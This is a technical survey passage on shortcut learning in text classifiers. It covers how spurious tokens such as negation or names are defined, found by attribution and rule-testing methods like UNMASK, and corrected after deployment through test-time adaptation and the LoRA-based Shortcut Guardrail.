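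Negation is less simple because changing how often it appears also changes how well adjectives predict the label. Let β₊ be the share of positive reviews that use a plain verb ("was delicious") rather than a negated one ("wasn't bad"), and β₋ the same share for negative reviews. Negation is uninformative about the label if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective is uninformative if β₊ = 1 − β₋. If both shares are 90%, negation is uninformative, but a positive adjective appears in 90% of positive reviews and only 10% of negative ones. Lowering β₋ to 10% would make the adjective uninformative, but 90% of negative reviews would then use negation, making it a strong cue. Negation and the adjective are both uninformative only if exactly half the reviews of each kind are negated. Even then, adding or removing "not" reverses the sentiment.

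A word can predict the label without affecting it, or the reverse. Statistics about single words can't distinguish these cases, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge. He also points out that neither criterion singles out negation. Both treat "wasn't" and "delicious" the same way, so anyone who calls negation words a shortcut needs a further reason.

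Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, provide the most useful distinction for someone planning a correction. They define two probabilities for a feature x and a label y:

- **The probability of necessity** is the chance that a text with feature x and label y would lose that label if something else that fits the context replaced x.
- **The probability of sufficiency** is the chance that a text without x and with some other label would get label y if someone added x.

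Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient for the label. They acknowledge that this definition is strict, since context can modify the effect of almost any feature in language. They divide spurious features into irrelevant and necessary ones. A director's name is irrelevant to sentiment, because replacing it changes nothing. "Not" is often necessary without being sufficient. If one sentence says that a sum will grow over time and the next says it will not grow, a reader needs the "not" to recognise the contradiction. The probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are averages over contexts, so a usually irrelevant word like "Titanic" can still be necessary in a particular text.

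The two kinds of feature need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, distinguishes invariance tests, where an irrelevant change should not affect the prediction, from sensitivity tests, where a minimal change reverses the correct label and should also reverse the prediction. An invariance test is appropriate for an actor's name, but a model whose prediction stayed the same when "not" was added or removed would usually be wrong.

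### What happens when each kind is removed

Joshi and colleagues compared irrelevant and necessary features on MNLI. The irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to the end of some second sentences so that 25% of examples contained it and 90% of those were neutral. The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences. Overlap does not guarantee entailment, but changing the shared words often changes the label. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but not "The teacher paid the doctor".

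Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which the feature, either word overlap or "!!", was independent of the label. They then erased the feature from the model's vectors by repeatedly finding a direction from which a simple classifier could predict it and projecting the vectors to remove that direction. After about 300 rounds, word overlap was much harder to detect, and accuracy had fallen sharply on the examples where overlap misleads. Erasing "!!" had little effect on accuracy. This fits the idea that the model needs overlap in combination with other features, so erasing overlap destroys those combinations too. They did not run this test on negation. By their argument, erasing negation should also reduce accuracy, but that is an extrapolation.

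Balancing the training data did not remove the effect of overlap either. Joshi and colleagues trained one model only on pairs with high overlap, using equal numbers of each label so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially on entailment. The two groups seem to require different knowledge. Pairs with high overlap may require knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", while pairs with low overlap may require knowing that northern Canada is cold. In the same experiment with "!!" in place of overlap, performance was about equal on both groups.

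Removing a feature's influence after deployment can correct only some shortcuts. According to Joshi and colleagues, the main problem with necessary features is that the model never learned their rarer combinations, such as double negation. Reducing the influence of "not" would not teach it those combinations. Removal may help more when the feature is irrelevant, because the model may already have adequate evidence for the right answer but give the shortcut more weight, as CLIP did with spiders on beaches.

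The size of the problem is also hard to measure. To test whether a model relies only on word overlap, researchers need pairs that have high overlap but are not entailments, and creating them changes other words or the grammar. RoBERTa-large correctly classified 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI's own evaluation data but only 56.2% of those in HANS. BERT correctly classified 82.5% and 12.9%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as certain passives, so some of the difference is probably due to unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

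### How far the contrast with images holds

Some image shortcuts can't be removed by covering a patch. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for finding which regions of an image a shortcut uses. It compares the suspect model with one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as a patient's sex. For each model, OSCAR ranks image regions by attribution across the whole test set. It then measures how closely the suspect model's ranking matches the attribute model's, after accounting for the similarity of both to the balanced model's ranking. A high partial correlation suggests that the suspect model uses the same evidence as the attribute model.

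Achara and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 images in which only 50 broke the link between sex and the label. With one common network, the partial correlation was about 0.96 for hair colour in photos of faces and 0.91 for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. As they added more exceptions to the training data, the correlation for faces became negative, which they interpret as a sign of a localised cue. The correlation for X-rays moved towards zero, which suggests a diffuse cue, such as shadows from breast tissue that spread across much of the image. They caution that this is a human explanation and may not match how the models work. If it is right, covering the shortcut would also cover much of the lungs, much as deleting "not" from a sentence also changes its meaning.

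OSCAR is of limited use after deployment because it needs two additional models and training data with the attribute recorded. It also assumes that a given region means roughly the same thing in every image. This assumption fails for text, since the fifth word of one comment has no particular relation to the fifth word of another.

Images can also contain several shortcuts at once. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022) argues that this is common and that reducing one can increase reliance on others. In UrbanCars, a set of car images, the background and an object near the car are both shortcuts. Alavi found that an ordinarily trained classifier was 98.5% accurate on data resembling its training set. Accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the background was misleading, 10.1 points when the object was, and 61.4 points when both were. Accuracy in the worst group was 20.0%.

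In Alavi's comparison, most automatic methods that used no shortcut labels had worst-group accuracy between about 23% and 32%. One reached 60.3%, though its results varied widely between runs. Another, ShortcutProbe, reached 88.5% using only the correct classes of a validation set as extra labels. Training with interventions on a list of shortcuts written by a person did best, at 94.1%, but this was only about 6 points higher than ShortcutProbe.

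A compact cue can be harder to correct than a spread-out one. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) examined how image classifiers continue to use a cue after it is removed from the picture. On UrbanCars, corrections worked slightly better for backgrounds than for nearby objects. According to the paper, the object interacts more strongly with features of the car and scene, which makes it harder to reconstruct what the model's internal state would have been without the object. This resembles the problem with "not".

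Some text shortcuts, though, are easy to remove. If every email from one source begins with the same fixed prefix, a short program can delete the prefix before the email reaches the model, and the rest of the message keeps its meaning. The "!!" in Joshi and colleagues' experiment is a similar cue. In both cases, the cue is irrelevant in every context and someone has noticed it.

None of these studies directly compares correction in the two media. TACT comes closest, because Liu, Qiao and colleagues applied the same procedure to images, audio and text. But the text experiment used a different model from the image experiments, measured worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy, and started from a known shortcut, whereas the sources of the shift in the two ImageNet datasets were unknown. TACT's larger gain on CivilComments is therefore weak evidence about which medium is easier to correct.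 A fair comparison would plant shortcuts of the same strength in both media, including some that are also necessary evidence, and give the method the same information about each.

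## Finding suspect tokens from the model itself

TACT's test on CivilComments started from a known shortcut. Someone who has a model but doesn't know of any shortcuts in it can start by measuring which tokens most influence its predictions. This requires unlabelled text and, for most of the methods below, access to the model's weights. The resulting list contains tokens that are valid evidence as well as shortcuts, so someone still has to judge each one.

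### From single texts to a list of suspects

A basic version of the procedure has six steps, none of which needs a correct label:

1. Run the model on a few thousand unlabelled texts and record the label it predicts for each.
2. Give every token in each text an attribution score for the predicted label.
3. Add up the scores of pieces that belong to the same word, then average each word's scores over all its occurrences, separately for each predicted label.
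4. Drop or penalise words that occur only a few times, because their averages are unreliable.
5. Read the top of the list alongside several texts that contain each word.
6. Replace or delete the suspicious words and check whether the predictions change.

Several formulas can supply the scores in step 2. Let x_i be the starting vector of token i, and f_c the model's score for label c before it converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient ∇f_c with respect to x_i, written g_i here, is a list of numbers that gives how fast the score changes as each entry of x_i changes. The simplest attribution is the length of this list, ‖g_i‖, known as the gradient norm. Gradient times input uses the dot product instead:

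s_i = g_i · x_i.

Gradient times input estimates how much the score would fall if x_i shrank to zero. The estimate can be poor because it uses the slope at only one point. Suppose a score equals x until x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input is zero, even though the score would fall by 1 if x went to zero.

Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over m steps between a baseline input b, which stands for missing information, and the real input x:

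s_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇f_c(b + (k/m)(x − b)), summing from k = 1 to m,

where the gradient is again taken with respect to token i. In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5, which gives the correct attribution of 0.5 × 2 = 1. The baseline might be a zero vector or the vector of BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word.

Scores are safer to use than probabilities when averaging over many texts. With two labels, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the score. That factor is the same for every token in a text, so it doesn't affect how the tokens rank under the first two methods. But it is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5, so texts with confident predictions would hardly count in the average.

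Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) built such lists for BERT classifiers in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*. They used attention scores, which record how strongly the vector that BERT passes to the final layer draws on each token. To keep rare words from topping the list by accident, they subtracted λ/log(1 + c) from the logarithm of each word's importance, where c is the number of times the word occurs. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, a word that occurs once loses 5.8 and a word that occurs 100 times loses 0.9. The choice of λ matters somewhat, since the top 50 words for λ = 4 and λ = 10 overlapped by 56%.

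### Why valid evidence also scores high

Fine-tuning strengthens the model's response to any token that helps predict the training labels. If reviews that mention Spielberg are mostly positive, the model learns to respond to his name much as it responds to "terrific", and both get high attribution scores.

Wang and colleagues found that the most important words for a film-review classifier included "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating". Human annotators judged only one of the top 50 to be a shortcut. Attribution can also give a shortcut a lower score than valid evidence, as it did for the actor's name in the "not bad" review. A high score is therefore a reason to examine a token, but examining only high-scoring tokens can miss shortcuts.

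### Tests with planted shortcuts

Attribution methods often disagree about the same text. To find out which ones can be trusted, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted shortcuts in training data, so they knew which tokens should rank first (*Will You Find These Shortcuts?*). They used short film-review sentences (SST-2), full-length film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. They made each dataset 20% larger by adding copies of existing examples, with made-up tokens inserted and labels set according to those tokens.

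The simplest shortcut was a single token that determined the label. In a second version, the token determined the label only if another special token was present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the two-token versions, Bastings and colleagues also put one of the tokens alone into some ordinary examples without changing the label.

They then checked that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. They measured success by precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted. They counted only the top token for the one-token shortcut and the top two for the others. Here are the precision ranges across the datasets for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in sequence.

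| Method | BERT, one-token shortcuts | BERT, two-token shortcuts | LSTM, all shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–58% | 35–100% |
| Integrated gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 69–99% | 47–71% | 71–100% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 98–100% | 59–88% | 66–100% |

LIME hides random subsets of a text's tokens and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the classifier's output. It is the only one of the four methods that works with queries alone, without access to the model's weights, but it needs a lot of them (3,000 per text).

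For BERT, the gradient norm did best overall, but small changes in how an attribution is computed can make it much less precise. Taking the mean of the gradient's entries instead of its length lowered precision to between 34% and 46%, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. For example, the gradient (3, −3) has a mean of 0 but a length of 4.2. The precision of integrated gradients fell to 14% on one dataset with a padding token as the baseline, even when they were computed from scores. The gradient norm also has no sign, so it doesn't show which label a token favours, but replacing the token and looking at the new prediction does.

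In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post on the same experiments, Filippova and Ebert (2022) recommend the gradient norm for checking BERT classifiers that read a single text. They also propose combining scores across many texts to find patterns more automatically. The experiments ranked tokens within individual texts, so they do not show how well a ranking based on combined scores would work.

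Planted tokens that determine the label perfectly are probably easier to find than natural shortcuts. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) criticises earlier tests for covering only such extreme cases. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) used a weaker cue, inserting "honestly" into Yelp reviews with a probability that rose from 0% for one star to 100% for five stars. They measured the word's effect with SHAP, which estimates a token's average contribution across different combinations of the other tokens. In BERT, "honestly" contributed 1.58 towards a five-star prediction, compared with about −0.01 for an ordinary token. Its contribution fell to 0.53 when they reduced the insertion probabilities in training by a fifth.

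*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tested a planted shortcut in classifiers that read both images and text, and found that a "Site:" line raised the text's share of attribution from 41.2% to 72.9%.

### Filtering by comparing datasets and replacing words

Wang and colleagues used two filters to separate shortcuts from valid evidence. The first runs the same classifier on two datasets for the same task, such as film and restaurant reviews. It scales the importance scores in each dataset to a range from 0 to 1, then looks for words whose scores differ widely between the two. For example, "good" should matter in both datasets, but "Spielberg" matters only for films.

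This step needs a second collection of texts but no labels. It mistakes some valid evidence for shortcuts, such as "delicious", which is important in restaurant reviews but rare in film reviews. It can also miss shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava object that the comparison works only if one of the datasets lacks the shortcut, which is rarely true when the same annotation practices produced both. For example, comparing MNLI with SNLI might well miss the negation cue.

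The second filter replaces each remaining word with similar words, such as "Spielberg" with the names of other directors, and measures how much the classifier's accuracy changes. A large change suggests a shortcut, because the meaning should have stayed about the same. In one product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Three annotators judged each word after each step, and the table gives the share of the top 50 words that they considered shortcuts.

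| Dataset | Importance alone | After comparing datasets | After replacing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Measuring accuracy requires labels. Someone without them could instead count how often swapping a word changes the prediction, although Wang and colleagues did not test this. Both measures can miss a shortcut that covers a whole group of words. If a toxicity classifier responds equally to every name for a religious group, swapping one name for another won't change its prediction.

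In a separate test, the classifier was trained to distinguish surgeons from other physicians on data that strongly linked gender to occupation. Six of the top ten words on the list were gendered words or titles, and the top 50 contained 9 of the 12 words that should have been irrelevant.

Finding shortcuts was easier than correcting them. When Wang and colleagues masked the confirmed shortcuts at test time without retraining, accuracy on reviews from other domains changed by at most 0.34 points. For the surgeons and physicians, masking narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 5.5 to 4.1 points but lowered overall accuracy from 97.5% to 94.8%.

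### Comparing the model with its base

Someone who has the weights of both the fine-tuned model and its base model can look for suspect tokens without any texts. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) feeds each vocabulary token to the encoder by itself, before and after fine-tuning, and finds the tokens with the most similar output vectors. A token whose neighbours change from neutral words to strongly positive or negative ones may have become a shortcut.

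The paper shows this on Amazon reviews, using training data in which "movie" was associated with negative reviews and "book" with positive ones. Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" in RoBERTa included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed", "disappointing" and "wasted". The fine-tuned model represents "movie" much as it represents a word of criticism, which helps explain why shortcut tokens get high attribution scores.

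To rank tokens, the method finds each one's 100 nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning and scores it by how much the classifier's average probability for one label changes between the two sets. "Movie" scored 67.4 in the model trained on biased data and 0.09 in one trained on unbiased data. "Film", which had no planted link to the label, scored 0.03 in both.

The method is less precise on natural shortcuts. On SST-2, annotators agreed that 53% of the top 50 tokens were spurious, compared with 32% for Wang and colleagues' method. These figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different models and asked annotators different questions. Precision was 43% for toxic comments and 40% for Amazon reviews.

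Even the confirmed tokens need further review. For SST-2 they include "not", and Wang and colleagues' confirmed shortcuts for Yelp include "cannot". Negation words are often needed to determine the label, even though they do not indicate it by themselves.

A change in neighbours may also be something the model was right to learn. For example, "refund" could move towards negative words when a model learns to classify product reviews, which would usually be useful. The method also misses biases that the base model already had, because it looks only for changes during fine-tuning.

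### UNMASK: testing proposed rules

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline, tests patterns that may involve several words or both sentences of a pair. On MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python code, for example a check for whether the second sentence contains "no" or "never". This produced 625 rules.
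2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule does what its description promises, and GPT-4o repairs faulty ones. After the pipeline removed near-duplicates, 172 rules remained.
3. A statistical test looks for rules associated with a label and repeats the test on held-out examples. The pipeline keeps the ten rules with the best combined score for strength of association, frequency and precision.
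4. A screening step takes examples where a rule points to the wrong label. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
5. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of texts while trying to preserve their correct labels. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the label still fits.
6. The pipeline compares the classifier's probabilities before and after the edits. A rule passes if its label's probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant at the 1% level.

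Removing a pattern of more than two shared words lowered the probability of entailment by 15.0 points on average, and removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points. Of the nine rules that passed for BERT, RoBERTa did not significantly depend on three, all contradiction rules. A list of suspects for one model may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same data.

The rule that failed for both models matched examples with "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence and "never", "none" or "no" in the second. It had the strongest association with a label (odds ratio 10.0). Ravuru and Srivastava cite it as a strong cue that the models do not use, but the evidence that the models don't use it is weak. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, about as much as for some rules that passed, and the test had only 27 edited examples.

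Several of the steps need data that a holder may not have.

| Step | Training data used | Possible substitute after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing rules | Texts without labels | Deployment texts |
| Testing association with a label | Texts and labels | None without labels |
| Screening for wrong predictions | Texts and labels | None without labels |
| Editing texts | Texts with the rule's associated label | Deployment texts for which the model predicts that label |
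| Measuring the change in probability | None beyond the edited texts | None needed |

Ravuru and Srivastava did not test these substitutes. Using the model's own predictions instead of the correct labels in the second step would show which patterns correlate with its predictions, but not whether they correlate with the correct labels. Without the filter, all 172 rules might need edits. Generating and checking edits for ten rules cost about $7, so doing this for all 172 would cost roughly $120 at the same rate.

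The editing test also depends on the quality of the edits. A reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved the correct label (90% for inference and 98% for toxicity). Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any single pattern.

A human still has to decide which of the confirmed patterns are spurious. On CivilComments, all ten rules passed for both models, and the largest effect came from a rule that matched insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points. Insults are usually good evidence of toxicity, so making the model ignore them would probably do harm. Six of the other rules contained identity terms, which are much better candidates for correction.

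On film reviews, 13 rules had enough examples to test, and none passed. These rules matched sentiment words such as "excellent" and "awful". Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the test correctly ignores valid evidence. Another reason may be that an edit has to preserve the sentiment, so it can remove "excellent" only by expressing the praise in another way. An unchanged prediction then shows that the model recognises both wordings.

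### Shortcuts that are not in single tokens

Attribution scores do not make word overlap easy to recognise, even if they correctly highlight every shared word. Bastings and colleagues point out that people would struggle to recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted tokens. UNMASK can express word overlap and text length as rules, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot detect shortcuts based on style or topic.

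Zhou and colleagues planted several kinds of shortcuts in training data and fine-tuned BERT on it. They then compared its accuracy on test data with the same correlation and on test data with the correlation reversed.

| Shortcut | Dataset | Same correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "honestly" | Yelp | 63.4% | 36.4% |
| Mention of a country or a city | Yelp | 65.0% | 38.1% |
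| Formal or casual style | GoEmotions, online comments | 89.1% | 30.2% |
| Opinion of a beer's aroma, when the task is to rate its palate | Beer reviews | 91.2% | 69.5% |

The first two shortcuts each reduced accuracy by about 27 points, but their attribution scores were very different. "Honestly" contributed 1.58 towards a five-star prediction, while a country name contributed only 0.19 on average. The test reviews used countries and cities that had not appeared in the training reviews, so BERT had learned something about the two categories. A list of individual words would split this effect among many fairly rare place names. Grouping words by category before averaging would make the pattern easier to see, but someone has to think of the right category.

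In the beer reviews, the words that influence the prediction may look legitimate. If the model rates the palate as good because a review says "incredible smell", attribution might highlight "incredible", a sensible word for a sentiment classifier to use, even though it refers to the aroma here. A reader can notice this mistake only by checking what each highlighted word describes.

Style is spread even more widely, through vocabulary, sentence length and grammar. A holder who suspects that the classifier relies on style could have a language model rewrite deployment texts in a formal and a casual style, then compare the classifier's predictions on the two versions. Zhou and colleagues used such rewriting to build their datasets, and they warn that it may change the correct label of a middling review. Someone would have to read a sample of the rewritten texts to check for this before treating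 a changed prediction as the classifier's error.

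## Updating the model on unlabelled deployment text

Besides searching deployment text for suspect tokens, someone with the model's weights can train the model further on that text. Test-time adaptation does this with a training signal computed from the model's own outputs instead of correct labels. Some versions need preparation during the original training. Fully test-time adaptation works on a finished model, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that its training signal is unreliable.

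Most research on these methods concerns corrupted inputs, new sensors or changes of style, which can make an input unfamiliar to the model. When a shortcut fails, the new texts may closely resemble the training texts, but a word in them no longer appears with the same label.

### Training the model to be more confident

The standard training signal is entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is. If the model gives label c the probability p_c, the entropy is

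H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, summing over the labels.

It is zero when one label has all the probability. With two labels it is highest, at about 0.69, when both are equally likely. Entropy minimisation adjusts some of the weights to reduce the average entropy over a batch of n texts:

L = (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ), summing from i = 1 to n.

*Tent* (2020) introduced the best-known version, which updates the model on each batch as it arrives and carries the changes over to the next. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) gives the reasoning behind the objective, which is that many shifts make a model less confident without changing its top label. If fog lowers the probability of "car" from 95% to 60%, "car" is still the top label, and it is still right, so making the model more confident does no harm.

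This reasoning doesn't hold for shortcut errors. According to *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (2021), language-understanding models are over-confident when a text contains a strong shortcut. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) points out that, for a text with one correct label, entropy minimisation raises the probability of the label the model already ranks first. If that label is wrong, the model becomes more confident in its error.

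The invented film-review classifier from earlier can show this in numbers. Suppose its score is now

s = w₁a + w₂v(1 − 2n),

with w₁ = 3 for the actor's name and w₂ = 2 for the adjective, and the probability of "positive" is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The review "[Name]'s film is dull", with v = −0.5, scores 3 − 1 = 2. The classifier therefore calls it positive with 88% probability, entirely because of the name.

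The slope of the entropy with respect to the score is −s · p(1 − p), which is −0.21 here, so raising the score lowers the entropy. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 adds 0.21 to the name's weight. It also subtracts 0.105 from the adjective's weight, because the adjective was evidence against the wrong prediction. The table shows the effect of training on this one review. The last column is for a review that the classifier initially got right, "[Name]'s film is atrocious", with v = −1.6.

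| Training steps | Weight of the name | Weight of the adjective | Entropy, "dull" review | Probability of "positive", "dull" review | Probability of "positive", "atrocious" review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 0.37 | 88.1% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 3.21 | 1.90 | 0.31 | 90.6% | 54.4% |
| 5 | 3.88 | 1.56 | 0.18 | 95.7% | 79.9% |

A single step makes the second prediction wrong. A real batch would also contain reviews without the name, and some of these would have the opposite effect. For example, a step on "The film is bad", which scores −2, adds 0.21 to the adjective's weight. The outcome depends on the mix of texts because the objective has no term for whether a prediction is correct.

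Entropy minimisation also fails to distinguish the two worlds described earlier, in which either feature A or feature B has become unreliable. When A and B disagree, the score and the slope of the entropy are both zero, so these texts produce no update. When A and B agree, the update strengthens both equally. The model's confidence on those texts rises above 98.8%, but it is still right only half the time.

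Many methods train only on low-entropy predictions to avoid learning from errors. *HyperTTA* (2025), which classifies hyperspectral images, uses predictions above a confidence threshold, or the most confident 30% if too few pass. Such a filter removes uncertain predictions but keeps confident errors caused by a shortcut. In the two-world example, a 90% threshold would keep only the texts where A and B agree, and half of those predictions are wrong. *HyperTTA* also restores the original weights before each batch so that errors can't build up, but this would not help either, because each new batch contains the same kind of error.

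A model can reach zero entropy by giving every text the same label with complete confidence. *CAMA* (2026) describes how entropy minimisation reinforces an existing bias in a vision-language model until its predictions collapse this way, and proposes an objective that discourages the collapse. Such an objective keeps predictions spread across the labels, as they already are in the two-world example, but it doesn't ensure that each text gets the right label.

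### Why normalisation works differently in transformers

*Tent* changes only a small part of the network, the normalisation layers. In many image models these are batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x as

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ² are the feature's mean and variance across a batch of inputs, γ and β are learned numbers, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After training, the layer normally uses averages of μ and σ² stored from the training data. Suppose a feature averaged 5 in training but averages 2 on new, darker photos. Re-estimating μ on the new photos recentres the feature without labels or gradients.

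Transformers such as BERT use layer normalisation. The formula looks the same as in batch normalisation, but μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries in a single token's vector. The layer calculates them for every token, both in training and in use. It stores no statistics from the training data, so there are none to re-estimate on deployment text.

Only part of Tent carries over to a text encoder. γ and β can still be trained by entropy minimisation, but the normalisation statistics cannot be re-estimated, and leaving out that step increased errors in the image experiments in *Tent*. In the standard BERT model, γ and β make up about 38,000 of roughly 110 million weights. Descriptions of Tent differ because only this training carries over. *An Investigation of Test-time Adaptation for Audio Classification under Background Noise* (2025) says that Tent requires batch normalisation,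 while *MixTTA* (2026) says the same of layer normalisation.

Re-estimating feature means and variances on deployment text may not correct a shortcut. Suppose toxic and harmless comments are equally common, and a word appears in 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones in training. If those percentages swap in deployment, the word still appears in half of all comments, so the mean and variance of a feature that records its presence stay the same even though its link to the label has reversed.

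### Results on text encoders

Su, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Perturbation Consistency Learning*, tested several of these methods on two sizes of XLM-R, a multilingual text encoder. In the main task, question answering, the model selects the words in a passage that answer a question. Two test sets contained noise from speech recognition, typing and machine translation, and the other two contained questions in other languages. All the methods updated only the layer-normalisation weights, since updating every weight gave similar results. Here are the average shares of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

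| Method | Smaller model | Larger model | Samples per second, smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.9% | 61.7% | 226 |
| Tent | 57.2% | 63.5% | 97 |
| EATA, which trains only on reliable predictions | 57.0% | 63.6% | 96 |
| OIL, which takes its targets from a more stable teacher model | 60.5% | 64.8% | 12 |
| Perturbation consistency learning | 60.0% | 64.9% | 105 |

Tent made the smaller model worse on all four test sets. It raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.5 and 4.4 points on the noisy questions but lowered it by 0.9 and 1.7 points on the multilingual ones. EATA's filter made almost no difference in either model.

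Su and colleagues attribute much of the problem to dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training. Tent runs the model in training mode, which switches dropout back on in a transformer. In a common image network without dropout, training mode affects only batch normalisation. Dropout makes the transformer's predictions less stable, and Tent then trains the model on them. When Su and colleagues reduced the dropout rate on one of the noisy test sets, Tent's results gradually improved.

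Their own method, perturbation consistency learning, switches dropout off in the encoder and replaces the entropy objective. It takes the final vector h for a text, makes a second version h′ by applying dropout and random noise, and trains the model to give both versions similar predictions. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

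KL(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′_c log(p′_c / p_c), summing over the labels,

where p and p′ are the predictions from h and h′. It needs only one pass through the encoder, which makes it over eight times as fast as OIL.

None of these tests involved a known shortcut, but they show that entropy minimisation can harm a text encoder even on the kinds of shift it seems better suited to. In *Generative-to-Discriminative Test-Time Adaptation via Manifold-Aware Diffusion and Bayesian Distillation*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues report a similar problem in sentiment models that combine several kinds of input, where existing adaptation methods often produce confident but wrong predictions.

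Consistency is a more promising signal than confidence, but its usefulness depends on what changes between the two versions. Random noise in h does not correspond to any particular word, so a model could give the same answer with and without it and still rely entirely on the actor's name.

### How Shortcut Guardrail trains an adapter

Li and colleagues developed Shortcut Guardrail for use after deployment. It is designed for pretrained text encoders, according to the opening of the paper's revised abstract, reproduced in PulseAugur's *New framework mitigates AI model shortcuts at deployment time*. The method uses attribution to find suspect tokens, then trains a small LoRA adapter to keep the model's representation of a text consistent when individual tokens are missing, so that it depends less on any single token.

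LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is 768 × 768, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so together they have 12,288 trainable numbers, about 2% as many. B usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. The holder can undo the correction by removing the adapter.

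Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same input and different vectors to different inputs. In the masked form, one version has some of its content hidden. A standard loss for N texts is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(sim(zᵢ, zᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ′)/τ)],

where zᵢ is the vector for text i, zᵢ′ is the vector for its masked version, and both sums run from 1 to N. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Shortcut Guardrail's own loss may differ from this general form.

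Suppose N = 2 and τ = 0.07. If a text's vector has a similarity of 0.9 to its own masked version and 0.8 to the other text's, the text contributes 0.21 to the sum. If both similarities are 0.8, it contributes 0.69. Training lowers the sum, which makes each text easier to match with its own masked version.

Without the comparison with other texts, a model could satisfy the consistency requirement by giving every text the same vector. *DARE-EEG* (2026), which applies masked contrastive learning to recordings of brain activity, notes that consistency under masking alone does not prevent this.

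A similar combination has been useful for images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains LoRA adapters, which have fewer than 5% as many weights as the original model, to give the same piece of tissue similar vectors under different stains and scanners. The tissue is the same in both versions, so the method can safely treat any difference as irrelevant. Removing a token from a text may change its meaning, so the same assumption isn't safe there.

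Li and colleagues report that Shortcut Guardrail improves performance under distribution shift in sentiment classification, toxicity detection and natural language inference. Their abstract does not give the size of the improvements. The method needs no training data or named shortcut, so it is one of the methods that best fit someone who has only a finished encoder and new text.

### What happens to a word such as "not"

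Training for consistency is appropriate when the missing token is irrelevant, as a director's name is in a film review, but it removes a distinction needed for correct predictions when the token is necessary evidence.

If a method masks the fourth word in "The film is not good" and "The film is very good", both become "The film is [mask] good". Training brings each full sentence closer to this masked version, so it also brings the two sentences closer to each other.

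The size of this effect follows from a formula for vectors of length 1, which *DARE-EEG* also uses:

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 sim(a, b).

If both sentences have a similarity of 0.99 to the masked version, each is about 0.14 away from it. They are therefore at most 0.28 apart, so their similarity is at least 0.96. If their similarity were 1, they would have the same vector, and the final layer would have to give them the same label.

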